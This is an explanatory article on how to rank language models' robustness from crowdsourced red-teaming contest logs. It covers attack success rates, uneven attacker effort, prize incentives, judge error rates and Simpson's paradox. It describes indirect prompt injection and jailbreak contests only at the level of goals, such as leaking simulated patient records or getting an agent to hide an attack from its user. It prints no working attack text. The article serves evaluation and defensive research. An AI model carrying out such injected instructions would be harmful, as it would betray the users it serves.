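# Ranking model robustness from attack logs with uneven attacker effort

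## Crowdsourced attack contests and the logs they produce

AI red teaming means attacking an AI model on purpose to find out how it fails. AI companies do much of this work in private, but since 2023 some have also let the public join in. A contest here means an event or platform where many outside people try to make AI models misbehave and the organiser logs every attempt. These logs sometimes exceed a million rows, and organisers often publish a table that ranks the models by how frequently people broke them.

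Tables of success rates from these contests are hard to interpret because attackers mostly pick their own targets, stop when they like and differ a great deal in ability. A low success rate against a model may mean that the model is robust (hard to make misbehave), or that its attackers were beginners or gave up early.

### Who runs contests, and why

The first public event of this kind took place in August 2023 at the hacking conference DEF CON 31, where leading AI companies supplied their language models. The organisers included AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). A year later, the AI security company Gray Swan held a "Jailbreaking Championship", in which people tried to get models past their safety rules. According to Gray Swan (2024), 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000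 in prizes. The company then turned the championship into a permanent platform, the Arena.

The main example below is the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran on the Arena from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models.

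These events have since become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection.

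The main reason for paying strangers to attack models is that fixed sets of test attacks go stale, although they are cheaper and treat every model alike. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that existing security benchmarks still contain old attacks on old models, and that attackers who adapt have got past defences whose reported failure rate was zero. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped to analyse the same contest, similarly argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human contestants, like real adversaries, keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to a particular target. Gray Swan also invited the public because, in its view, nobody can predict what will happen when a model goes public, and an open contest is a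 controlled way to observe it.

People are useful as attackers because they adapt, but this also makes their results hard to compare. Unlike a fixed test set, a crowd doesn't give every model the same questions.

### One attempt, from target to verdict

An attacker signs in and sees a list of models under invented names and a list of behaviours, which are the specific forbidden acts the attacker tries to elicit from a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives examples from the 2025 challenge. In one, the model plays a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker has to obtain somebody else's records. In another, the model sells medicines under a rule that caps insulin at $35 a vial, and the attacker has to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. The patients, the shop and the software tools are all simulated.

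The attacker chooses one model and one behaviour, writes an attack and reads the response. In a direct attack, the attacker sends the text to the model as an ordinary message. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process while doing a task for someone else, such as an email or a web page. An attempt is one recorded try, of either kind, by one attacker against one model and one behaviour.

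An attempt counts as a break if the judge, whatever its form, rules that it elicited the behaviour. In the 2025 challenge, an automated judge ruled immediately, and attackers who disagreed could appeal to human experts. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers first read the model's reply and then decided whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues report that most submissions there had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the model had carried out the forbidden action, and a second judge scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion.

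The usual summary of all this is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = breaks ÷ attempts

The ASR depends on whether breaks are divided by attempts or by submissions. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. They divide breaks by attempts, which gives an ASR of 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The rates differ because about three quarters of the attempts were never submitted for judging, and dividing by attempts counts all of those as failures. This is mostly fair, since an attacker can usually see that a model has refused. But when an attacker overlooks a success or doesn't bother to submit it, the model looks slightly more robust than it was. From here on, ASR means breaks divided by attempts unless another denominator is stated.

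### What a log contains

In the invented log below, three attackers attack two models, Fir and Oak. The attempt number counts one attacker's tries at one behaviour on one model.

| Attacker | Model | Behaviour | Time | Attempt number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fir | Reveal record | 13:04 | 1 | No break |
| Ana | Fir | Reveal record | 13:06 | 2 | Break |
| Ana | Oak | Reveal record | 13:09 | 1 | Break |
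| Ben | Oak | Reveal record | 13:10 | 1 | No break |
| Ben | Oak | Reveal record | 13:11 | 2 | No break |
| Ben | Oak | Reveal record | 13:12 | 3 | No break |
| Cleo | Fir | Overprice insulin | 13:20 | 1 | No break |
| Cleo | Fir | Overprice insulin | 15:47 | 2 | Break |

Fir has two breaks in four attempts, an ASR of 50%. Oak has one in four, or 25%, and so looks twice as robust. But Ana, the only person who attacked both, needed two attempts on Fir and one on Oak. Oak owes its better figure entirely to Ben, who failed three times in as many minutes and never tried Fir. (Eight rows prove nothing about either model, of course. The same thing can happen with a million.)

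In LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft ran with two European research institutes from December 2024, teams tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. For each entry, Microsoft returned true-or-false flags, including whether the assistant had retrieved the attacker's email and whether it had then made a tool call. An entry succeeded only if every flag was true. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a dataset that the organisers later released from the contest.

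More columns would not fill the most important gaps, though. Cleo made her second attempt almost two and a half hours after her first, and she may have spent that time working out a better approach or taking a break. Ana may have practised for weeks on another platform before her first row. Ben may have stopped because he was bored, because he had to leave, or because he thought more attempts on Oak were hopeless. Each reason suggests a different guess about how a fourth attempt would have gone. Anyone who looked at Oak and decided not to try has no row in the log.

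Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of effort. Dziemian and colleagues deleted repeated copies of the same attack on the same model and behaviour, which is sensible if the aim is to count distinct attacks. But someone who sent the same text five times, hoping one copy would succeed by chance, appears to have tried only once.

### Why effort is uneven

An attacker's effort on a target can be measured in attempts, hours or money. It is uneven because attackers choose which model to attack and when to stop, and because they differ in skill.

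Organisers know that participants choose which model to attack, and they take some precautions. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each participant saw the models under a different random set of names and started on an effectively random model, but could then switch freely. The 2025 challenge also hid the models' identities, but Gray Swan (2025) lists each model under a single star name in the results, so attackers could presumably have told one another that "Capella" was easy. Attempts per model were very uneven, ranging from 118,905 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 57,382 on Llama 3.1 405B, apart from OpenAI's o3, which joined late and received only 13,958.

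Attackers' decisions to stop matter most when models differ widely in how long they take to break. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first competition the open-source models from Chinese labs often broke within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Clever attackers could usually break those within about a day. Someone with one free evening would therefore break the easiest models and abandon the hardest, and the log for an abandoned model would show a series of failures with no success at the end.

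A few skilled attackers account for a large part of what a contest finds. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the 2025 challenge, the top ten attackers made 8,955 distinct breaks, about one in seven of the total. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several models with minor changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The mix of people also shifts over time. Attacks on agents (models that take actions with software tools) demand more technical knowledge than attacks on chatbots did, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

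Differences in attackers' patience and talent bias the comparison when they correlate with which model is attacked. Prizes can cause this, for instance by drawing strong attackers to one model while beginners gather on another. If the differences were spread evenly across models, they would only add noise, which would average out in a large enough contest.

### How prizes steer the attackers

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how attackers could win a share of the 2025 challenge's $171,800 prize pool. About half, $86,000, was for those with the most breaks. An attacker could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour. Attackers competing for rank therefore had good reason to leave a target after the first break, so the log contains little evidence of how easily they could have repeated it. Every combination also counted the same, however hard the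 model, so it made sense to break the easy ones first.

Under such a rule, an attacker with only a few days to spend might never get to the hard models. The leaders did, presumably because they had nothing else left to break. The top five tied at 924 breaks each, out of a possible 968 across 22 models and 44 behaviours.

Gray Swan divided another $45,000 into three equal pools and split each evenly over the breaks made in a given period. If there were 3,000 breaks in a period, each would have been worth $5. But Gray Swan paid nobody whose total winnings came to less than $100, so at $5 a break, a person with no other winnings needed twenty breaks to be paid. Someone stuck on four had little reason to continue, while someone with eighteen had a strong incentive to find two more on the weakest model available.

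The contest broke ties by speed, which determined who among the five leaders received $2,000 and who received $1,000. The contest also released new behaviours every Saturday at 1 pm Eastern time, which favoured people who were free then. Attackers in a hurry tend to reuse whatever has just worked elsewhere and put off targets that need thought, so they make many quick attempts, and their high attempt counts reflect rather little work.

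The bounties for first breaks, $25,800 in all, created the opposite incentive. Gray Swan offered $300 to the first person to break all of a week's new behaviours on a given model. This gave strong attackers a reason to choose a hard model that nobody had yet finished and stay with it to the end. Once someone had won the bounty for a model, others no longer had that reason to attack it. Beginners had little chance of winning these bounties, but a separate $5,000 was set aside to give $100 each to the first 50 newcomers to achieve any break, which gave them a reason to look for the easiest model on the list.

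Scoring rules affect how teams distribute their effort. In LLMail-Inject, each level (a fixed combination of task, model and defence) started at 40,000 points. Microsoft reduced a team's score by 5% for every team that had solved the level earlier, down to a floor of 30,000, then multiplied the result by 0.85 for every team that solved the level, including itself. A level with one solver was worth 34,000 points to that team, but if ten teams solved it, the first kept only about 7,900. This gave teams a strong incentive to look for levels that others had failed, and a limit of one entry per minute kept them from submitting large numbers of guesses quickly.

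Organisers can also assign models instead of letting participants choose. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, each participant works on one model for 25 minutes, then rotates to the next until they have worked on all of them.

### When uneven effort does no harm

Plenty of red teaming involves no ranking. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) advises organisers to decide beforehand whether they want to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a broad range of them or assess the risk of a specific one. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers worked on a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to disclose a flaw (*To Err is AI*, 2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) contrasts the 2024 event with the previous year's, where people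 looked for prompts that drew unwanted responses from several models.

When a contest tests a single model to produce a list of flaws, it hardly matters that one hacker spent ten minutes and another spent two days. Uneven effort can still leave gaps in coverage. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure kept to harms that were easy to produce, and that more complex risks could go completely untested. The organiser can fill such gaps by assigning people to test those risks.

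*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. It makes much the same distinction, noting that its argument applies less well to exercises that mainly collect examples of bad behaviour. The problem arises when someone compares models by dividing breaks by attempts, as Gray Swan did in 2025 for all 22, because Ben's three quick failures then count towards Oak's score.

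## What a robustness ranking should estimate

Oak's ASR of 25% correctly summarizes four rows in the invented log, but people who read a ranking want to know how Oak would hold up against attackers outside the log. Statisticians call a number calculated from data an estimate, and the quantity it should approximate an estimand. We can judge whether 25% is too low for Oak only after specifying the estimand.

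In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who expects the treatment to help other patients is using them to estimate survival in a wider population. A doctor who calls the treatment better also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects or price. No doctor would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however large the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates often do the equivalent.

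### Comparable quantities, validly measured

They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands make sense to compare. Measurement validity requires that each ASR soundly measure its own estimand. A bigger contest provides more data, which reduces only random error and so doesn't help meet either condition.

They define the estimand with a "probabilistic threat model" that has three parts, written (s, D, C). The success criterion, s, is the true rule for whether a response counts as the forbidden behaviour, as an ideal expert would apply it. D is the distribution of attackers' goals, which covers the forbidden things they want and the weight each one gets. C is the set of conditions, such as the attackers' resources, what they know and how often they may try. In a contest, the judge stands in for s and the list of behaviours for D. The organiser controls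 only part of C, because attackers decide which models to attack and for how long.

Changing any of the three changes the estimand. For example, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena counts a break only if the model also hides the attack from the user, a condition that Gray Swan notes earlier research had largely ignored. Without this rule, the Arena would have recorded more breaks against the same models.

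The goals can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would therefore have looked far worse than it was.

A benchmark's estimand can change between two reports. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, puts Opus 5 at 4.8% on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported and began testing with filters that pass some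 requests to an older model, so the two figures are not evidence that Opus 5 became weaker.

The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* compares two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established rival. With their own method, they generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. With the rival, they generated one response per request. So 0.89 roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds, while 0.31 estimates the chance that a single try does.

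If each try independently succeeds with probability 0.01, then 392 tries produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. A uniform chance of about 0.6% per try would be enough for 0.89. This doesn't prove that the rival method was better, because its single try came after 500 rounds of refinement. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count the best of 392 tries, taken from those 500 intermediate versions. They also sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack method and the randomness of the model's output set high, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

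AI developers' own reports are hard to compare for the same reason. According to a 2026 VentureBeat table, Anthropic gives success rates for Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI gives a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different test, and Google publishes no figure for prompt injection.

### Four quantities a contest could estimate

Suppose we draw an attacker at random from a mix of attackers and a behaviour at random from a list, using the same mix and list for every model in the ranking, and have the attacker attack one model. Let p be the chance that one attempt by this attacker breaks the model on this behaviour. Let T be the number of attempts the attacker would need for a first break if they never gave up, with T infinite if they would never succeed. E stands for an average over these draws and P for a probability.

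| Quantity | In symbols | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | α = E(p) | Forecasting how many breaks a given volume of attacks will cause |
| Break within a budget of b attempts | F(b) = P(T ≤ b) | Choosing how many suspicious attempts to allow before suspending an account |
| Mean effort to first break, up to a limit L | R(L) = E(min(T, L)) | Judging whether a new safeguard costs attackers enough to be worth having |
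| Share of behaviours ever broken | S = behaviours broken at least once ÷ all behaviours | Deciding whether to release a model when a single break would do lasting harm |

Success per attempt suits cases where many targets each face one attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, reaching every AI agent that summarises one of them. If α is 1%, the attacker can expect about ten successes. A contest's ASR would estimate α if the same mix of people had made the same number of attempts at each behaviour on each model.

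A budget makes more sense when one attacker can keep trying. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies limit how fast customers can query a model and may suspend those who abuse it. Anthropic likewise considers it unrealistic to give an attacker many attempts, since each one raises the risk of detection. A small b is therefore appropriate for a model behind a monitored website. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can attack it all year without anybody noticing, so the relevant b is very large.

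The mean effort also measures how soon the breaks come. He and colleagues compute it by counting the attempts up to the first success, or the full budget if every attempt fails. Without this limit, one unbreakable behaviour would make the average infinite. This average is known in survival analysis as a restricted mean, and it can also be expressed in hours or money. One can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one automated attacker needed 484 attempts per request to break Llama 3.1 8B on 95% of requests, while another needed 320.

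The share of behaviours ever broken, S, ignores how hard each break was. This suits a developer who is listing things to fix or is worried about irreversible harm. But S can only rise as more people attack for longer, so a comparison has to hold the number of attackers and their effort constant. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received more than eight times as many attempts as o3, so a lower S for o3 would be weak evidence that it is more robust. S can also stop distinguishing models when nearly every behaviour gets broken. In that challenge, the attackers who tied for the lead broke so many behaviours that S averaged at least 95% across models.

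For all four quantities, the order of the models can depend on the mix of attackers. He and colleagues gave each of several automated attack methods 100 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. One method broke a gpt-oss model, from OpenAI's open-weight family, on 71% of the requests and GPT-4o on 54.5%. Another broke the gpt-oss model on only 22.5% and GPT-4o on 85%. Among attackers who each used one of these two methods, GPT-4o would rank as more robust only if more than about 79% chose the first. Either order can be correct, so the organiser has to decide which attackers the ranking is about, perhaps everyone who entered the contest or a group that resembles the criminals a bank expects.

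### Two models that swap places

The budget can reverse the order of two models even when the attackers are identical. Suppose that every attempt on model A succeeds with probability 0.02, whatever the behaviour. Model B has a probability of 0.5 on a tenth of the behaviours and zero on the rest. If attempts are independent, the chances of a break within b attempts are:

Model A: F(b) = 1 − 0.98ᵇ

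Model B: F(b) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5ᵇ)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Break within 1 attempt | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Break within 10 attempts | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| Break within 100 attempts | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Mean attempts, limit 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Mean attempts, limit 100 | 43.4 | 90.2 |
| Behaviours broken with unlimited attempts | 100% | 10% |

On a single attempt, B looks two and a half times as vulnerable as A. The two are almost level at five attempts, and A becomes the more vulnerable at the sixth. By the hundredth, an attacker has broken A on most behaviours, while B has barely changed. A company that cuts attackers off after three attempts should therefore prefer A, but one that expects patient attackers should prefer B. B's weaknesses also lie in a few places that a developer could try to repair.

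As the attempt limit rises, ranking by mean effort puts B ahead of A slightly later than ranking by the chance of a break does. With a limit of eight attempts, attackers break B less often than A (10% against 15%), but they still make slightly fewer attempts on B on average (7.40 against 7.46). This is because B's few breaks happen almost immediately, while A's happen at any point up to the limit. An organiser who says only that the ranking "accounts for effort" therefore hasn't specified which model should rank higher.

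Real models fall somewhere between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would be 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some targets were much harder than others, so the easy ones fell early and the hard ones remained. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in both mathematics problems and attacks. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially for any one item, but its average over many items of unequal difficulty can shrink far more slowly.

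Two models with the same success rate per attempt can therefore have very different curves. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the randomness of one model's output. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most extreme settings. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose with randomness, because many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding now had a small chance on each try, which adds up over 49 tries.

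Feng and colleagues use the spread of difficulty across requests to predict attack success at large budgets. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results of 100 attempts per request. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. However, the attempts came from programs that tried again in the same way each time. Human attackers learn from failure and also get bored, so a curve fitted to their first few attempts may poorly predict the results of the next hundred.

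Crossings like the one between A and B occur in practice. Feng and colleagues found one attack method that was weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) shows the same for defences of image classifiers, where the budget is how much an attacker may alter the picture. For some pairs of defences, the one that is better at the standard budget is worse at a larger one.

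### When the judge errs more on one model

So far, the judge has been perfect. In reality, a judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real breaks that it recognises, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as breaks. If α is the true chance of a break per attempt, the ASR will on average be

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the two rates are the same for every model, the judge shrinks the gap between any two models by a factor of TPR − FPR but doesn't change their order. If the rates differ, equally robust models can have different expected ASRs. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems both have a true α of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but one has an expected ASR of 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system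 (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60), and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46). The judge overcounts breaks on the first system and undercounts them on the second, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

There is good evidence that judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automated judges with human ones on five target models and found especially low agreement on DeepSeek and Qwen3.

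The largest human check is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these responses, another widely used judge was right 45% of the time for unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for unmodified requests to a larger Gemma model. Judges would probably be more accurate in a contest, because this sample included only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The difference between the two models still suggests that judge errors could affect some models' scores more than others.

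The formula shows that using the same judges for every model can still distort the gaps between models, because the same judges can have different error rates on different models. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) had four judges score the same stored responses, and all four agreed on the direction of every comparison even though the success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. However, each comparison was between two kinds of input to the same model, so the judges did not have to cope with two models' different styles. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) states that using the same five judges for every model leaves the gaps between models intact. Its conclusions about the order held whether it required one judge's vote or all five, but this check addresses only strictness and not mistakes that the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours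 on which judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

False positives matter most when real breaks are rare, as they are in contests. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan reports ASRs between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If two models both have a true rate of 2%, and a judge catches 90% of real breaks on each but has a false positive rate of 1% on one and 3% on the other, their expected ASRs are 2.8% and 4.7%. The Arena's judges must have had a false positive rate below 1% on Opus 4.5, since a 1% rate would by itself have produced an ASR of about 1%. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. At a 1% false positive rate, a model that nobody can break has a 63% chance of at least one recorded break within 100 independent attempts.

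If an organiser knows both error rates, it can reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the earlier example. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates from a small set of human-labelled responses, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected figure. For a ranking, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's performance on each model separately.

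In a contest, a small labelled set won't be enough to measure the judge's false positive rate, because a thousand harmless responses would contain only about five false positives if the rate were 0.5%. Having people check every recorded break is more practical, and in the Arena it would have taken fewer than 9,000 checks. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the breaks that the judge missed. The appeals in the 2025 challenge could catch missed breaks but not false positives, because attackers had good reason to contest rejected attempts but no reason to report breaks they hadn't earned.

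## How raw success rates mislead

ASRs can misrank models even when the judge makes no mistakes. Besides the model's robustness, an ASR depends on who chose to attack the model, when they stopped, whether they reused attacks that had worked, and when the model joined the contest. Any of these factors alone can distort a ranking, so the examples below isolate each one and assume a perfect judge.

An unequal number of attempts does not by itself bias success rates. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study of 38,961 attacks, one model received on the order of ten thousand attacks and the other types of model about a thousand each. The extra attacks only make that model's rate more precise.

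### Experts gather on one model

In this hypothetical example, two models, A and B (not the earlier pair), face only expert and novice attackers. The percentages below are the true rates, so chance plays no part.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Expert breaks | 90 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| Novice attempts | 100 | 900 |
| Novice breaks | 1 (1%) | 18 (2%) |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
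| All breaks | 91 (9.1%) | 33 (3.3%) |

Experts and novices both break A less often than B, so A is more robust against each group. Yet its overall ASR is almost three times as high as B's.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups removes or reverses a difference that holds within every group. It is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects about fifty years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid data. Among people with known infections, a larger share died in Italy than in China because those in Italy were older, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

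The reversal follows from the fact that a pooled rate is a weighted average. If experts make a share w of the attempts on a model, then

ASR = w × expert rate + (1 − w) × novice rate

Model A's raw ASR is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%, and model B's is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.3%. Experts made most of the attempts on A and novices made most of the attempts on B, so comparing the two rates mainly compares experts with novices. If each group had made half of the attempts on each model, the ASRs would have been 5.5% for A and 8.5% for B.

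This bias makes a model look weaker the more it attracts strong attackers, and a bounty on a hard model is meant to attract them. An imbalance smaller than nine to one can still misrank the models. If experts make 64% of the attempts on A and 36% of those on B, the two models have the same raw success rate, about 6.7%, and any greater imbalance puts them in the wrong order.

A reversal is impossible if experts made the same share of the attempts on every model, or if even novices broke B more often than experts broke A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers don't choose their targets at random, and uneven skill can badly exaggerate or hide a gap without reversing it.

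Besides differing in skill, attackers choose which behaviours to attempt, and some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in scenarios where it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, but 8.9% where it called software tools. Three other models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested in the computer scenarios. Gemini's overall ASR therefore includes a type of scenario where it did especially badly, while theirs do not.

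Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how much such gaps can distort rankings. In one simulation, eight imaginary security products each faced some of six kinds of attack, with about a third of the product-attack combinations missing. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. One product that had faced mostly sophisticated attacks fell from second place to fifth. In another simulation, where every system took every test, ranking by average score recovered the true order exactly. Kang deliberately gave some strong products the hard tests and some weak ones the easy tests, so the results show how bad the problem can get but not how often it occurs.

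An analyst who splits the log into groups to correct for this has to choose the groups with care. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that data alone, "however large", can't settle whether the pooled or the split rates give the right answer. That depends on what causes what. Attackers' initial skill affects both which model they choose and how likely they are to break it, so it makes sense to compare models among attackers of similar initial skill. Splitting by something that the model affects can create a new bias.

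Contest logs don't record attackers' skill, so an analyst can easily make the mistake of inferring it from the results, for example by calling anyone with at least one break an expert. Suppose equally skilled people each make ten attempts on one model, some on a model that breaks on 2% of attempts and others on one that breaks on 10%. About 18% of the people attacking the first model would get a break and count as experts, compared with 65% on the second. These experts would have success rates of 10.9% and 15.4%, and everyone else would have a rate of zero on both models. Sorting people by their results would therefore shrink a fivefold difference between the models to a factor of 1.4 among the experts.

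Comparisons between kinds of attack have the same problem. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studies a game in which players try to get a password out of a model. The paper estimates how often each kind of attack would succeed if players had to use it against a randomly chosen model and level. It avoids comparing raw success rates because the model, the level and the game's set-up all confound them.

The attacker and model columns show whether the same people attacked both models and how many attempts each person made. If Ana made 2% of the attempts on one model and 40% on the other, the models' success rates probably aren't comparable. The behaviour column similarly shows whether the attempts on both models targeted the same behaviours, some of which are harder to elicit than others. To judge an attacker's skill, an analyst needs results from outside the comparison, such as the attacker's record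 on other models.

### Attackers stop when they succeed

One very persistent attacker can dominate a pooled ASR. Averaging the attackers' individual success rates counts everyone equally, but the result is badly misleading if attackers stop after their first break.

Let every attempt on a model succeed with the same probability p, whoever makes it and whatever happened before. The chance that an attacker's first break comes on attempt k is p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and an attacker who then stops has a personal success rate of 1/k. Adding up over all values of k gives the average personal rate:

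Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × 1/k = p ln(1/p) ÷ (1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 10%, the average is 25.6%. It's easy to see why it has to be too high. One attacker in ten succeeds immediately and has a personal rate of 100%, which already contributes ten percentage points to the average. Those who succeed on the second attempt contribute another 4.5 points, those who succeed on the third another 2.7, and so on.

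The average personal rate is still too high when attackers can give up. If anyone who fails ten times quits with a personal rate of zero, the average falls only to 23.5%. The distortion is also proportionally larger for more robust models. At a true rate of 1%, the average personal rate without a limit is 4.7%, so a tenfold difference between two models appears as a 5.5-fold difference.

The pooled rate, which is total breaks divided by total attempts across all attackers, avoids this problem. Each attempt adds p expected breaks regardless of what happened before it, so the expected number of breaks is p times the expected number of attempts. This holds whether attackers stop at the first break, at the tenth failure or for reasons unrelated to their results. As the number of attackers grows, the pooled rate converges on p.

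Statisticians have long used stopping rules of this kind on purpose. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered how to estimate the frequency of a type of blood cell. Counting 1,000 cells might give 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require, or 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish reliably from 2%. It's more efficient to keep counting until a fixed number of cells of that type have turned up, a method called inverse sampling. According to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010), DeGroot later showed that fixing the number of trials and fixing the number of successes are the only efficient plans for unbiased estimates.

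Inverse sampling does leave a small bias in the pooled rate. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), Haldane proved that if someone stops after m successes in n trials, the unbiased estimate is

(m − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

and not m ÷ n. If ten attackers each stop at their first break and make 100 attempts between them, the pooled rate is 10%, and Haldane's estimate is 9 ÷ 99, or 9.1%. With a thousand attackers and 10,000 attempts, the two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The manual page R Documentation's *egeom* gives an equivalent formula for repeated runs that each end at the first success, and points out that it doesn't work for a single run. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a close relative, (m − 1) ÷ n, from work on confidence intervals.

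Real attackers eventually stop, so their behaviour is closer to the sampling examined in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008), which ends at a target number of successes or a maximum number of trials, whichever comes first. This still doesn't bias a large pooled sample if p is constant, but in a contest p is far from constant.

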